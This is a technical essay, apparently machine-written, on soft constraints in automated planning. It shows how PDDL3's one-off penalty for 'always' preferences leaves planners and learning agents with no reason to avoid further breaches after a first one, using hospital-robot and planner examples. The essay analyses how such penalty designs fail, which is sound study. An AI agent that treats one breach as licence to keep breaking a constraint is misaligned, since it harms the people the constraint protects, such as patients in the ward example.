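# Penalties that charge only for the first violation of a soft constraint, and what agents do afterwards

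## Soft constraints and how their violations are counted

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. The person who sets the goal often also cares about how it is reached. For example, they may want a delivery truck to stay clean on its rounds, or a rover's battery never to run low. A soft constraint is a condition on behaviour that an agent may break, but breaking it adds a numerical penalty. The agent looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty.

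A common approach is to apply a fixed penalty if the agent violated the constraint at any point. After the first violation, further violations add nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to limit the damage. This matters most where a first violation is likely or unavoidable. The problem is easiest to see in planning, where a published language defines how violations are counted.

### Plans, states and the always constraint

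A planning problem includes an initial state, which lists the facts that hold at the start, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. Carrying it out from the initial state S₀ produces a sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, called a trajectory or run. If a clean truck drives from Glasgow to London along a muddy road and then goes through a truck wash, the run has three states: clean in Glasgow, dirty in London, and clean in London.

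For a long time the standard planning language tested a goal only against the last state. By that test, the truck's plan meets the goal "truck clean" despite the muddy stretch in the middle. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added a small set of operators that let a goal refer to the whole trajectory. "Sometime" requires a condition to hold in at least one state, "at-most-once" allows it to hold during at most one unbroken interval, and "within" sets a deadline for it.

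The operator that matters most here is "always". Write S ⊨ φ for "the condition φ is true in state S". Then:

(always φ) holds on S₀, …, Sₙ if and only if Sᵢ ⊨ φ for every i from 0 to n.

Planning researchers still use this reading; *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) gives the same definition. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, has two notations for it, G φ (G for "globally") and □φ. A single state in which φ is false makes the formula false, and no later state can make it true again, so washing the truck in London cannot restore "always clean".

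From here on, a *breach* is one occasion on which the condition is false. A run *violates* the constraint once it contains a breach, no matter how many more follow.

No valid plan may break a hard constraint. A planner can discard a partial plan the first time it breaks a hard "always" constraint, so a second breach never occurs. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, 2007) describes a planner that does this with hard temporal constraints. A plan that breaks a soft constraint is still valid. Gerevini and Long describe a soft constraint as a condition that the user would prefer to see satisfied but may give up because satisfying it costs too much or conflicts with other constraints or goals. Plans with one, two or fifty breaches are therefore all candidates, and they are ranked by a violation metric, the rule that turns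 a run's breaches into a number to minimise.

### The is-violated count in PDDL3

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for planning problems. Drew McDermott developed the original version with the committee of the 1998 planning competition, and later competitions extended it. Gerevini and Long wrote PDDL3 for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006. They wanted plan quality to count for more. In problems without numerical quantities, earlier versions could measure quality only by the size of the plan. The new features were demanding, and only five of the twelve competing planners handled them, according to the results in *5th International Planning Competition* (Gerevini, 2006).

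In PDDL3, a soft constraint or soft goal is called a *preference*. The user gives each preference a name and refers to it with the expression `is-violated` in the plan metric, the formula the competition used to rank plans. Gerevini and Long define `(is-violated name)` as the number of distinct preferences with that name that the plan does not satisfy. They consider only whether the plan satisfies a constraint and do not distinguish degrees of satisfaction.

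A single always preference with weight 10 takes two lines:

```
(preference p1 (always (clean truck1)))
(:metric minimize (* 10 (is-violated p1)))
```

Only one preference is named `p1`, so the count of unsatisfied preferences with that name is 0 or 1, and the metric is 0 or 10. A run scores 10 whether the truck is dirty in one state or in every state. The count can rise above 1 only if several preferences share the name, which happens when a quantifier such as "for every truck" stands outside the preference. Even then, each truck's own preference adds at most 1.

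Gerevini and Long's example has the same `p1` alongside two other preferences, `p2` with weight 5 and `p3` with weight 1. A plan that fails `p1` and `p3` scores 11, which is worse than the 6 scored by a plan that fails `p2` and `p3`. The first plan would score 11 no matter how long the truck had been dirty.

They also show how to give a constraint C priority over the length of the plan. An ordinary weight is awkward for this, because it would have to exceed any time cost that could possibly arise. They propose instead to minimise

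(is-violated C) + 1 − 1/(total time).

For any plan that takes at least one unit of time, the part after the first plus sign lies between 0 and 1. A plan that keeps C therefore scores below 1 and a plan that breaks C scores 1 or more, so time matters only when comparing plans that all keep C or all break it. This works as intended for the first breach. But later breaches don't change the score, so a quick plan with fifty breaches beats a slightly slower plan with one.

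In the original definition, `is-violated` counts the preferences violated, so a single always preference adds at most one, however many times the plan violates it. An online guide to the language by Green and Dolejsi instead explains `is-violated` as the number of times the plan has violated a constraint. On that reading, a truck that got dirty on five separate occasions would score 50 in the two-line example.

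Gerevini and Long give practical reasons for their weighting scheme as a whole. They wanted a simple quantitative first attempt, and a competition needs an unambiguous way to rank plans. Treating a constraint as either kept or broken also suits some operators other than "always". A plan that fails "sometime visit Paris" never visits Paris, so no plan can fail it more often than another. But plans that fail an "always" constraint can differ greatly in how much of the time they violate it. Gerevini and Long list a degree of violation among possible extensions, and their first example is the amount of time for which a plan violates an "always" constraint, but they left it out of the 2006 language.

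### Preferences that cost something every time

The same language has a second kind of preference, and Gerevini and Long count its violations differently. A user can attach a preference to an action's precondition to express that the agent should ideally perform the action only when some condition holds. If the condition is false at v occurrences of the action in the plan, a preference with weight k adds a penalty of v × k to the metric.

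Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith give the example of a robot that picks up blocks. A preference named `econ` on the pick-up action is violated when the block is heavy, and it has weight 40 in the metric. A plan that picks up three heavy blocks therefore gets a penalty of 120. They compare such preferences to conditional action costs, which apply to an action only in certain circumstances.

Both rules can appear in one metric. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long's 2006 workshop paper, lists the preferences for one of the competition's test problems, a shopping problem in which trucks buy goods at markets and carry them to a depot. An always preference with weight 2 is violated when two trucks are at the same market at the same time. A precondition preference with weight 1 is violated when a truck drives away from a market and leaves purchased goods behind. Two trucks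 that meet at a given market add the same amount to the penalty whether they stay together for one state or twenty, and meeting there again adds nothing. A truck that leaves goods behind adds 1 every time it does so.

*LPRPG-P* (Coles and Coles, 2011), a paper on a planner for PDDL3 preferences, gives the general rule that a precondition preference incurs a penalty each time the agent applies the action while the condition is false, and every other preference incurs a penalty only once. The single penalty for an always preference therefore comes from how PDDL3 defines its violation count, not from planning itself or the use of `is-violated`. The language's designers chose a different definition for precondition preferences a few lines later. A user could attach "truck clean" to the drive action so that every dirty drive is penalized. That would be a somewhat different constraint, since a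 dirty truck that stood still would incur no penalty.

### Monitors, rewards and discounting

A planner builds its plans step by step and must track, at each step, which constraints the plan so far has already broken. Most of the planners discussed here do this with a monitor, a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of positions) that reads the run state by state and records whether a constraint still holds. *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search* (Baier, Hussell and colleagues, 2006) translates each temporal preference into such an automaton and adds its current position to the planner's description of the world. For precondition preferences, the system uses a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent performs the action under the wrong conditions. The program therefore implements the two charging rules differently, storing a yes-or-no fact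 for each temporal preference and a running number for each precondition preference.

Coles and Coles draw the monitor for an always constraint with two positions. It starts in "satisfied" and stays there while the condition is true. At the first state in which the condition is false, it moves to E-Vio, meaning that the plan can never satisfy the preference from then on. No arrow leads out of E-Vio, which makes it an *absorbing violation state*, so the monitor stays there whether or not the condition holds in later states. Coles and Coles remark that a planner has to detect when a plan has already violated a preference because it need not penalise the violation further. Monitors are convenient, but the penalty rule does not depend on them. Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, translate soft trajectory constraints into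 a simpler planning problem without any automata.

The planning problems so far are deterministic, in that each action has a known result. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error, usually works with a more general model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step. A penalty is a negative reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

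r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 at the first step counts in full, and the same penalty ten steps later counts for about 3.5. A learner can therefore gain by postponing a breach that it cannot avoid, which an undiscounted plan metric would not reward.

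In a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the present step, and a truck's present state does not show whether it was dirty an hour ago. A designer who wants to penalize only the first violation therefore has to add that history to the state. The usual way is to pair each state of the world with a state of the monitor and apply the penalty when the monitor enters the violation state. Penalizing every step at which the truck is dirty requires no such memory.

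### The marginal penalty

Comparing these charging rules takes one more definition. Let P(n) be the total penalty for a constraint after n breaches, with P(0) = 0 and discounting left aside. The *marginal penalty* of the nth breach is

P(n) − P(n − 1),

the extra penalty that this breach causes, given the ones that have already happened. An agent that has just committed its first breach cannot undo P(1). What bears on its next choice is P(2) − P(1).

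For an always preference with weight w, P(n) = w for every n ≥ 1. The first breach has a marginal penalty of w and every later one has a marginal penalty of 0, so this is a *one-off charge*. For a precondition preference with weight k, P(n) = nk. Every breach has a marginal penalty of k, so this is a *per-breach charge*. A one-off charge is the extreme case of a *saturating penalty*, whose marginal value falls to zero after some number of breaches. A fine of 10 per breach, capped at 30 in total, also saturates, but only after the third breach.

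The number of violations, n, depends on what the designer counts as one violation. If a truck stays dirty through five consecutive states, that is five violations when each dirty state counts separately, but only one when each unbroken dirty stretch counts. With a penalty of 10 per violation, the total is 50 under the first method and 10 under the second, while a penalty applied only to the first violation is the same under both.

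## Why a second breach costs nothing

Breaches after the first add no penalty because the monitor is structured to penalize only the first. Increasing the constraint's weight, by any amount, does not change this.

### A violation state with no exit

The monitor for □p enters its absorbing violation state, Vio, at the first breach and stays there. If the run then continues for a fixed number of steps, the monitor is in Vio throughout, whether there are no further breaches or one at every step. A penalty that depends only on the monitor's state must therefore be the same in both cases, so each breach after the first adds nothing to the penalty. This holds whether the designer applies the penalty once, when the monitor enters Vio, or at every step it spends there.

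Once a run breaks an "always" constraint, nothing later in the run can repair it. In the theory of concurrent programs, such a constraint is a safety property, which requires that some bad thing never happens, for example that two processes never use the same resource at once. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard formal definition in *Defining Liveness*. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can make satisfy P. They call the bad thing "irremediable" for this reason. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a sequence a bad prefix. For □p ("always p"), the shortest bad prefix ends at the first state in which p is false.

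This definition works well for proving a program correct, because one bad prefix is enough to reject the program, whatever it would have done next. It causes problems when a designer uses it to set penalties for an agent that will keep acting after the breach.

Other constraints leave room for repair. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) use four verdicts for a constraint while a run is in progress: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. "Sometime visit Paris" is temporarily violated until the visit and permanently satisfied afterwards, so the agent has something to gain by going. An always constraint goes straight from temporarily satisfied to permanently violated, so the agent cannot repair a breach.

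Monitors with more than two states have the same problem if they contain such a dead end. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that checks robot arms against safety rules, including one that requires a stable grip on an object until release. The monitor for that rule alternates between a state for an empty gripper and a state for a held object, but an unstable grip sends it into a rejecting state that it never leaves. Huang and colleagues call this kind of monitor "inherently one-shot". The final state doesn't show whether the robot steadied the object a moment later, how long the grip was unstable, or whether it slipped again.

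Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, faced the same problem with traffic rules for automated cars. They wanted to penalize a car each time it overtook on the right, so they reset the monitor to its initial state after every violation. A penalty based only on a monitor that isn't reset ignores later violations, even though the sequence of states after the first one shows whether the car overtakes on the right again.

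### Six trips past a ward

Suppose a hospital robot has six deliveries to make. The short route takes 3 minutes and passes through a ward that the robot should never enter. The detour takes 8 minutes. The robot minimises its total travel time plus a one-off penalty of 20 if it ever enters the ward. Each crossing counts as one breach.

If the robot takes the detour on all six trips, its total is 6 × 8 = 48. If it crosses the ward once, it travels for 3 + 5 × 8 = 43 minutes and incurs a penalty of 20, for a total of 63, the highest of any plan. Each further crossing saves 5 minutes and adds no penalty, so the total falls to 58, 53, 48, 43 and finally 38 for six crossings, the lowest of any plan.

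For any one-off charge, the best plan is either to stay out of the ward completely or to cross on every trip where crossing saves time. Let gᵢ be the time the robot saves by crossing on trip i. Once it has crossed on any trip, crossing on another trip i changes the total by −gᵢ, which is an improvement whenever gᵢ is positive. The charge affects only the choice between the two plans.

Now suppose that a spill blocks the detour on the first trip and the delivery cannot wait. The robot has to cross the ward on that trip, which is a *forced breach*, meaning a first breach it could not avoid. With a one-off charge of w, the total is 18 + w if the robot crosses on all six trips and 43 + w if it crosses only on the first. Crossing every time is lower by 25 whatever w is, so the robot also crosses on the other five trips, when the detour is open, whether the charge is 20 or 20,000.

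Charging 20 for every crossing changes the result. The total is then 18 + 120 = 138 for six crossings and 43 + 20 = 63 for one. After the forced breach, each further crossing saves 5 minutes but adds a charge of 20, so the robot takes the detour.

### How large the charge has to be

With no spill, a large enough one-off charge does keep the robot out of the ward. The charge has to exceed everything the robot could gain by crossing, which is 6 × 5 = 30. A per-breach charge has to exceed only the gain from a single crossing, which is 5. In general, the conditions for full compliance are

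one-off charge: w > g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

per-breach charge: k > gᵢ for every trip i

when all the gains are positive.

The designer must therefore know how long the run will last to set the one-off charge. A charge of 31 is enough for six trips, but a seventh raises the possible gain to 35, and the robot crosses every time. A per-breach charge of 6 works for any number of trips. So does Gerevini and Long's metric that maps total time to a value between 0 and 1. In the hospital example, where lower scores are better, full compliance scores about 0.98 and any plan that enters the ward scores more than 1. But the metric doesn't discourage further crossings when one breach is forced, because six crossings score about 1.94 and a single crossing about 1.98.

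Under a one-off charge, a good reason to cross on one trip can also lead the robot to cross on all the others. Suppose building work lengthens the detour on one trip to 23 minutes, so that crossing saves 20 minutes on that trip and still saves 5 on each of the others. The one-off charge is 31, just above the old threshold. Time plus charge now totals 63 if the robot always takes the detour, 74 if it crosses only on the difficult trip, and 49 if it crosses on all six. The robot therefore crosses every time, although nothing has changed on five of the trips. With a per-breach charge of 6, the total is 49 for crossing only on the difficult trip and 54 for crossing every time, so the robot crosses on that trip and takes the detour on the rest.

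A designer could avoid these calculations by setting a very large one-off penalty, such as 1,000. This would deter a first breach even on long runs or when the detour is awkward, but the robot would then accept almost 1,000 minutes of extra travel to avoid a first breach and none to avoid a second. That may be right for a condition that a single breach destroys, such as the secrecy of a password. It works badly when each breach does new harm, such as when every crossing disturbs the patients in a ward.

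If each breach is penalized up to a cap, the second breach adds to the penalty. Once the total reaches the cap, further breaches add nothing, just as they do when only the first breach is penalized.

### Likely accidents weaken the charge in advance

So far, the robot has known whether a breach would happen. With uncertainty, a one-off charge can lose force before anything has gone wrong. Consider one deliberate breach, and let q be the probability that at least one other breach occurs during the run. If the agent commits the deliberate breach, it pays w for certain. If it refrains, it pays w with probability q. The expected marginal penalty of the deliberate breach is therefore

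w − qw = w(1 − q),

or w times the probability that no other breach occurs. This assumes that the agent's choice does not affect q. The forced breach is the case q = 1. An agent that thinks it has probably broken the constraint already, but cannot check, is in nearly the same position.

Suppose the hospital robot has a 10 per cent chance of straying into the ward by mistake on each detour. Its chance of completing six detours without a mistake is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. With a charge of 20, its first deliberate crossing adds only about 10.6 to the expected penalty. For six detours to be better than six crossings, the charge w must now satisfy w × 0.9⁶ > 30, so it must be above 56. A per-breach charge k needs only to satisfy k × 0.9 > 5, because a crossing changes the expected charge for that trip alone.

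| Chance of an accident on each detour | One-off charge needed for six trips | Per-breach charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 5 |
| 10% | 56 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 114 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 255 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1,920 | 10 |

The one-off charge also has to grow with the number of trips, and faster than it would without accidents. At a 10 per cent accident rate, twelve trips require a one-off charge of about 212, while the per-breach charge stays at 5.6.

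Over a long enough run, even a small accident rate makes a breach almost certain. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models the runs of AI agents as a Markov chain, a process that moves between risk levels with fixed probabilities. Every agent left unsupervised indefinitely in this model reaches an absorbing state called VIOLATED with probability 1. If the agent cannot influence that probability, then q = 1 and an undiscounted one-off charge gives it no reason to avoid a deliberate breach at any point. This certainty comes from the model's structure, in which risk can build up but never recede, rather than from observing endless runs. The estimates for short runs are more informative. From the level called MILD, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3 per cent, which would reduce a charge of 20 to an expected marginal penalty of about 10.7. But these estimates cover violations of every kind,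 and an agent may be able to control some of them.

When a later breach is unavoidable, discounting still leaves part of the penalty for breaching now. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 20 incurred ten steps from now is discounted to about 7, so breaching immediately instead adds about 13.

### Charging a fixed amount at every step after the breach

A penalty that continues after the first violation still doesn't distinguish an agent that stops breaching the constraint from one that keeps breaching it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes reward monitors that apply such a penalty for safety rules, giving out a fixed amount for the rest of the run after a violation. The total can become very large, but the penalty depends only on the monitor's state, which further breaches don't change.

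In the hospital example, suppose the robot is penalized 20 on the trip when it first crosses the ward and 20 on every later trip, whichever route it takes. The totals under the three charging rules are as follows.

| Charge | Never crosses | Crosses on the first trip only | Crosses on all six trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 once | 48 | 63 | 38 |
| 20 for each crossing | 48 | 63 | 138 |
| 20 for every trip from the first crossing on | 48 | 163 | 138 |

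As long as the robot has stayed out of the ward, the continuing penalty works about as well as a per-breach charge. Under both, the total is 48 for full compliance and 138 for six crossings, and any charge above 5 is enough to prevent a voluntary first crossing. Tests in which the agent can always comply would therefore not reveal the difference. It appears after a forced breach on the first trip, when the robot incurs a penalty of 120 whatever it does next. Crossing on every remaining trip then saves 25 minutes, as it did under the one-off charge.

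The result is worse if, after the first breach, the designer penalizes the robot for every minute until it finishes its deliveries. A detour takes 5 minutes longer than crossing the ward, so each detour adds 5 minutes' worth of penalty. With a penalty of 1 per minute, the advantage of crossing on the five remaining trips rises from 25 to 50. The penalty for the first crossing therefore gives the robot an extra reason to cross again. The calculation of zero marginal penalty compared continuations of equal length, but here the robot can shorten the run by breaching.

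### When every policy has a zero chance of success

Some planning methods use no penalty and look for the policy most likely to satisfy the constraint. This is closely related to the one-off charge. If a policy π satisfies the constraint with probability Pr(π), its expected one-off charge is w(1 − Pr(π)). With no other costs in the problem, the policy that minimises the charge also maximises the probability.

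After an always constraint is breached, every policy has zero probability of satisfying it, so all policies count as equally optimal. If the hospital robot strays into the ward on its second trip, four more crossings score the same as four more detours. A planner that uses travel time to break the tie will choose the crossings, which take 12 minutes instead of 32.

*Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) defines failure states as those in which the maximum probability of satisfying the specification is zero under any policy. Its algorithm removes every action that might lead to a failure state, then treats any state left with no actions as a failure state too, and repeats until it finds no more. This helps an agent avoid failure states while it still can. But the objective doesn't rank what the agent might do once it is in one, so a second breach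 there adds no penalty.

The tie between policies can also exist from the first step. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot with a norm that all rooms must always be clean. The robot cannot satisfy this norm because a person in the simulated home keeps making new messes and the robot has to stop cleaning to recharge. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that maximising the probability of obeying all the norms together then gives no basis for choosing between policies.

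When policies are judged by the probability of obeying all the norms together, one unavoidable violation removes the incentive to obey the rest. The same robot may have a norm against letting people come to harm, which Kasenberg and Scheutz weight 40,000 times as heavily as the cleaning norm. The probability of obeying both is still zero because the rooms will not always be clean, so a policy that leaves broken glass where someone will step on it ties with one that removes the glass. A separate one-time penalty for each norm would avoid this, since a dirty room would trigger only the cleaning penalty and a first injury would still be penalized. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm with a penalty for each time step, so longer suspensions are penalized more.

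The same tie arises in robot motion planning. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, observe that most existing methods return no solution when every policy has zero probability of completing the task. They argue that how often the robot enters bad states still matters, and they minimise that frequency in such cases. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) includes a similar change of objective in the problem statement. The policy must reach a required probability of satisfaction if the task is feasible, and minimise the average cost of violations if the probability of satisfaction is zero.

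Checking feasibility only at the start of a run would miss many of these cases. A robot may begin with a 90 per cent chance of never entering the ward, which makes the task feasible, and then enter it by accident on the second trip. The chance of never entering is then zero, and the robot needs a second objective as much as a robot whose task was impossible from the start.

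## What planners do after a constraint is broken

A planner rarely examines every plan. It extends partial plans one action at a time and uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining work, to choose which to extend next. A penalty can therefore influence behaviour through both the score of the finished plan and the estimate that guides the search. In the planners described below, an "always" preference no longer influences either once it is broken.

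### How LPRPG-P scores a partial plan

LPRPG-P keeps a monitor for every preference except those attached to preconditions, and Coles and Coles give each position of a monitor one of four labels:

- Sat: the plan so far satisfies the preference.
- Unsat: the plan so far does not satisfy it, but a later action might change that.
- E-Sat: the plan satisfies it, and no later action can change that.
- E-Vio: the plan does not satisfy it, and no later action can change that.

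The monitor for an always preference can only go from Sat to E-Vio. The monitor for "sometime visit Paris" starts in Unsat and moves to E-Sat when the visit happens.

For each state S that the search reaches, the planner computes a preference violation cost, PVC(S). PVC(S) is the sum of the weights of all preferences whose monitors are in E-Vio, plus the penalties for any precondition preferences that the plan violated on the way to S. No later action can undo these penalties, so PVC(S) is a lower bound on the score of every plan that passes through S. An always preference with weight 10 raises PVC(S) by 10 at the first violation and has no effect after that.

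The planner builds a relaxed planning graph to estimate which actions are still needed. The first layer holds the facts that are true in S. The planner adds every action that those facts allow, then every fact that those actions would make true, and so on. It keeps every fact already in the graph, even if an action would make it false. It then extracts a relaxed plan from the finished graph, which is a rough list of the actions still needed.

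Coles and Coles give each fact and action in the graph a violation set, which lists the preferences that the plan would have to violate to reach that fact or action from state S. If a fact can be achieved in several ways, the planner keeps the one whose set has the lowest total penalty, so the relaxed plan avoids violations where possible. Facts in the first layer have empty sets because, in the paper's words, "any costs have already been paid".

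This is a sensible way to treat past penalties, but a broken always preference then contributes nothing further. The procedure that lists which actions would violate each preference skips every preference in E-Vio, and the planner adds soft goals only for preferences in Unsat. It will add "reach Paris" while the visit has not yet been made, but it never adds "get the truck clean again" after "always clean" has failed. The length of the relaxed plan falls to zero once the hard goals hold and every preference is either satisfied or in E-Vio, so a permanently broken preference adds no more to this estimate than a satisfied one. All of this follows from the remark that the planner need not penalise a violated preference further.

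### Continuing the example past the first breach

Coles and Coles explain their method with a small problem. The number v starts at 5, the number w starts at 0, and a fact f starts out false. The problem has the goal w = 1, one preference, (always (v ≥ 5)), and three actions.

| Action | Requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | v ≥ 1 | v falls by 1 and w rises by 1 |
| b | f | v rises by 1 |
| c | nothing | f becomes true |

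Performing only action a reaches the goal but lowers v to 4, which breaks the preference. The plan c, b, a also reaches the goal, and v never drops below 5.

The example shows why the planner has to consider preferences while it builds the graph. LPRPG-P uses a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear conditions, to decide how often to perform the actions that change numbers. Action b is missing from the first layer of actions because f is not yet true, so a linear program limited to that layer returns only action a, even with the penalty in its objective. Coles and Coles make the planner keep extending the graph as long as another layer might reduce the penalty for violations, so that b may appear.

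Their example stops at the first breach, but a small change takes it further. Let the goal be w = 4, so that every plan needs a four times. Give the preference weight 10, and let c require w ≥ 1. The planner now has to begin with a, which takes v to 4, and this first breach is forced. There are then two natural ways to finish:

- a, a, a, during which v falls to 3, 2 and 1
- c, b, b, a, b, a, b, a, during which v climbs back to 5 at the first b and stays at 5 or more.

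After the forced breach, the monitor is in E-Vio and PVC is 10. The planner no longer lists a as an action that violates the preference, so the linear program has no condition linking a to the penalty. The program now minimises only the number of actions, and its solution uses a three times and omits b and c. Performing a again reduces the number of actions remaining, whereas performing c leaves all three uses of a still to do. The heuristic therefore leads to the plan that ends with v at 1.

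LPRPG-P allows only preference violations in the metric, so both complete plans score 10, but the search is guided towards the shorter one. Once the search has a complete plan with score 10, it discards every state whose PVC is 10 or more. That includes every state after the forced breach, so the search never completes the plan that restores v. Coles and Coles point out that best-first search with this pruning finds a provably optimal plan if it has enough time and memory. Here a, a, a, a is optimal, because no plan can score below 10.

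The same planner handles precondition preferences differently. Suppose the user replaces the always preference with a preference that v be at least 6 before each use of a, which keeps v at 5 or more afterwards. Four uses of a in a row then incur a penalty of 40, because v is 5, 4, 3 and 2 before each use. The plan that restores v incurs a penalty of only 10, for the forced first use. LPRPG-P puts two copies of a in its graph. One requires v ≥ 6. The other does not, but it has the preference in its violation set and carries the penalty no matter how many times the plan has already violated the preference. The planner can therefore still reduce the total penalty by raising v.

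### HPLAN-P

Baier and his colleagues entered the planner HPLAN-P in the 2006 competition, where it won the track for non-numerical preferences. HPLAN-P uses a lower bound that they call the optimistic metric, which serves the same purpose as PVC. To calculate it, the planner assumes that the rest of the plan will violate no precondition preferences and will satisfy every temporal preference that can still be satisfied. The first violation of an always preference adds that preference's weight to the metric, and later violations of the same preference add nothing.

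The heuristic combines several quantities. One estimates how hard it is to bring each monitor to an accepting position, but after a breach the monitor for an always preference has no accepting position within reach. Another, the discounted metric, looks at how the plan metric M would change over a series of relaxed states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

M(s₀) + Σ (M(sᵢ₊₁) − M(sᵢ)) rⁱ

where r is a discount factor and the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. A broken always preference adds the same weight to M in every state, so it cancels out of every difference. It raises the total by a constant and cannot make one continuation look better than another.

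As described in 2006, HPLAN-P discards a partial plan only if its optimistic metric is worse than the best score so far, whereas LPRPG-P also discards ties. HPLAN-P's search could therefore keep the plan that restores v, but HPLAN-P outputs a new plan only when the metric improves, and restoring v does not improve it.

A year later, Baier and colleagues described the general method as compiling temporal preferences into preferences about the final state. For an always preference, the planner then only has to check whether the monitor is in an accepting state when the plan ends. This yes-or-no check does not count how many times the plan violated the preference.

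### Compilations into ordinary action costs

Another approach removes the preferences before the search begins, by rewriting the problem into one that an ordinary planner, which handles only goals and action costs, can solve. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) does this for soft goals that concern only the final state. Each soft goal becomes a hard goal that the plan can reach in two ways. A "collect" action has zero cost but requires the soft goal to be true, while a "forgo" action has a cost equal to the soft goal's value. Both actions come at the end of the plan.

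In 2015, Ceriani and Gerevini extended the method to always preferences in *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs*. In one example, a surveillance robot should keep all the doors of a room closed whenever it is outside. For each preference A, the compiler adds a fact called A-violated and rewrites the actions that can break A so that breaking it makes this fact true. No action makes it false again. At the end, the plan must include forgo(A), whose cost equals A's weight, if the fact is true, and can use collect(A) at zero cost if it is false. Leaving a door open for a moment therefore adds the same cost as leaving it open all night.

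The compiler has to work out which actions can break a preference. If an action's preconditions already require the condition the preference protects to be false, Ceriani and Gerevini class the action as "safe" for that preference. For example, if a truck should never be dirty, an action that requires a dirty truck and leaves it dirty is safe, because any plan that can use it has already broken the preference. This is correct when only the first violation counts, but it means that some "safe" actions affect the constraint only by prolonging a breach.

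Percassi and Gerevini extended the scheme to the other PDDL3 operators that don't involve explicit times, and they call such actions "neutral". During preprocessing, their compiler also deletes any always preference that the initial state already violates and adds its weight to the plan's starting cost. If a truck begins the day dirty, the planner receives a problem with no preference about keeping it clean. The total cost is still correct under PDDL3, but the planner has no reason to wash the truck, even though the user wrote "always clean" and the plan didn't cause the initial violation.

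One of Percassi and Gerevini's optimisations might charge for later breaches by accident. Some actions, which they call violators, break a preference whenever the agent performs them. For these, the implementation puts the preference's cost on the action itself and removes the forgo action. They do not say what a second use of the action costs. If the planner adds up action costs, it would charge the preference's cost again for each use. That would conflict with their result that a plan has the same total cost before and after compilation, so the implementation may include something to prevent it.

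Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), in *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning*, keep the monitor and store its position in an extra variable. Every plan must finish with a "penalize" action, which adds a penalty equal to the total weight of the constraints whose monitors are not in an accepting position at that point. They define the penalty for each constraint as either 0 or its full weight.

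Wright and colleagues recognise that a penalty applied at the end gives the search little guidance along the way. They therefore offer a second version based on reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that adds rewards and penalties during the run to guide an agent towards the same goal. In standard reward shaping, these additions depend on changes of position. A monitor for an "always" constraint stays in the same position after the first breach, so applying the penalty earlier would help the planner avoid that breach but not later ones.

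| System | When the weight enters the total | What records the violation | Does the objective include action costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPRPG-P | At the first breach | Monitor in E-Vio | No |
| HPLAN-P | At the first breach | Monitor with no accepting position in reach | Depends on the problem's metric |
| Ceriani and Gerevini | At the end, through "forgo" | A fact that stays true | Yes |
| Wright and colleagues, first version | At the end, through "penalize" | Variable holding the monitor's position | Yes |
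| Percassi and Gerevini | At the end through "forgo", or on the violating action | A fact that stays true | Yes |

The timing of the charge affects how well a planner can find a plan that avoids the first violation, but not how it ranks two plans that have both broken the preference. Later work on compilation has partly turned to hard constraints, which a valid plan cannot break. Examples are *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) and *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*.

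### Indifference and a preference for more breaches

Once a planner has broken the constraint, whether it does so again depends on the other terms in its objective, because a zero marginal penalty does not by itself favour further breaches.

If the metric contains only preference violations, a plan that restores a broken constraint scores no better than one that doesn't. In the extended example, the plan that lets v fall to 1 and the plan that restores it both score 10. Which one the planner returns depends on its search method, such as the heuristic it uses or the order in which it tries actions.

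The compilations, by contrast, subtract action costs from a plan's utility or add them to its total cost. PDDL3 allows this too. One of Gerevini and Long's sample metrics is the number of violated preferences plus ten times the fuel used. If every action in the example costs 1 and the preference has weight 10, the totals are as follows.

| Plan after the forced breach | States with v below 5 | Violations only | Violations plus action costs |
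|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| c, b, b, a, b, a, b, a | 2 | 10 | 19 |

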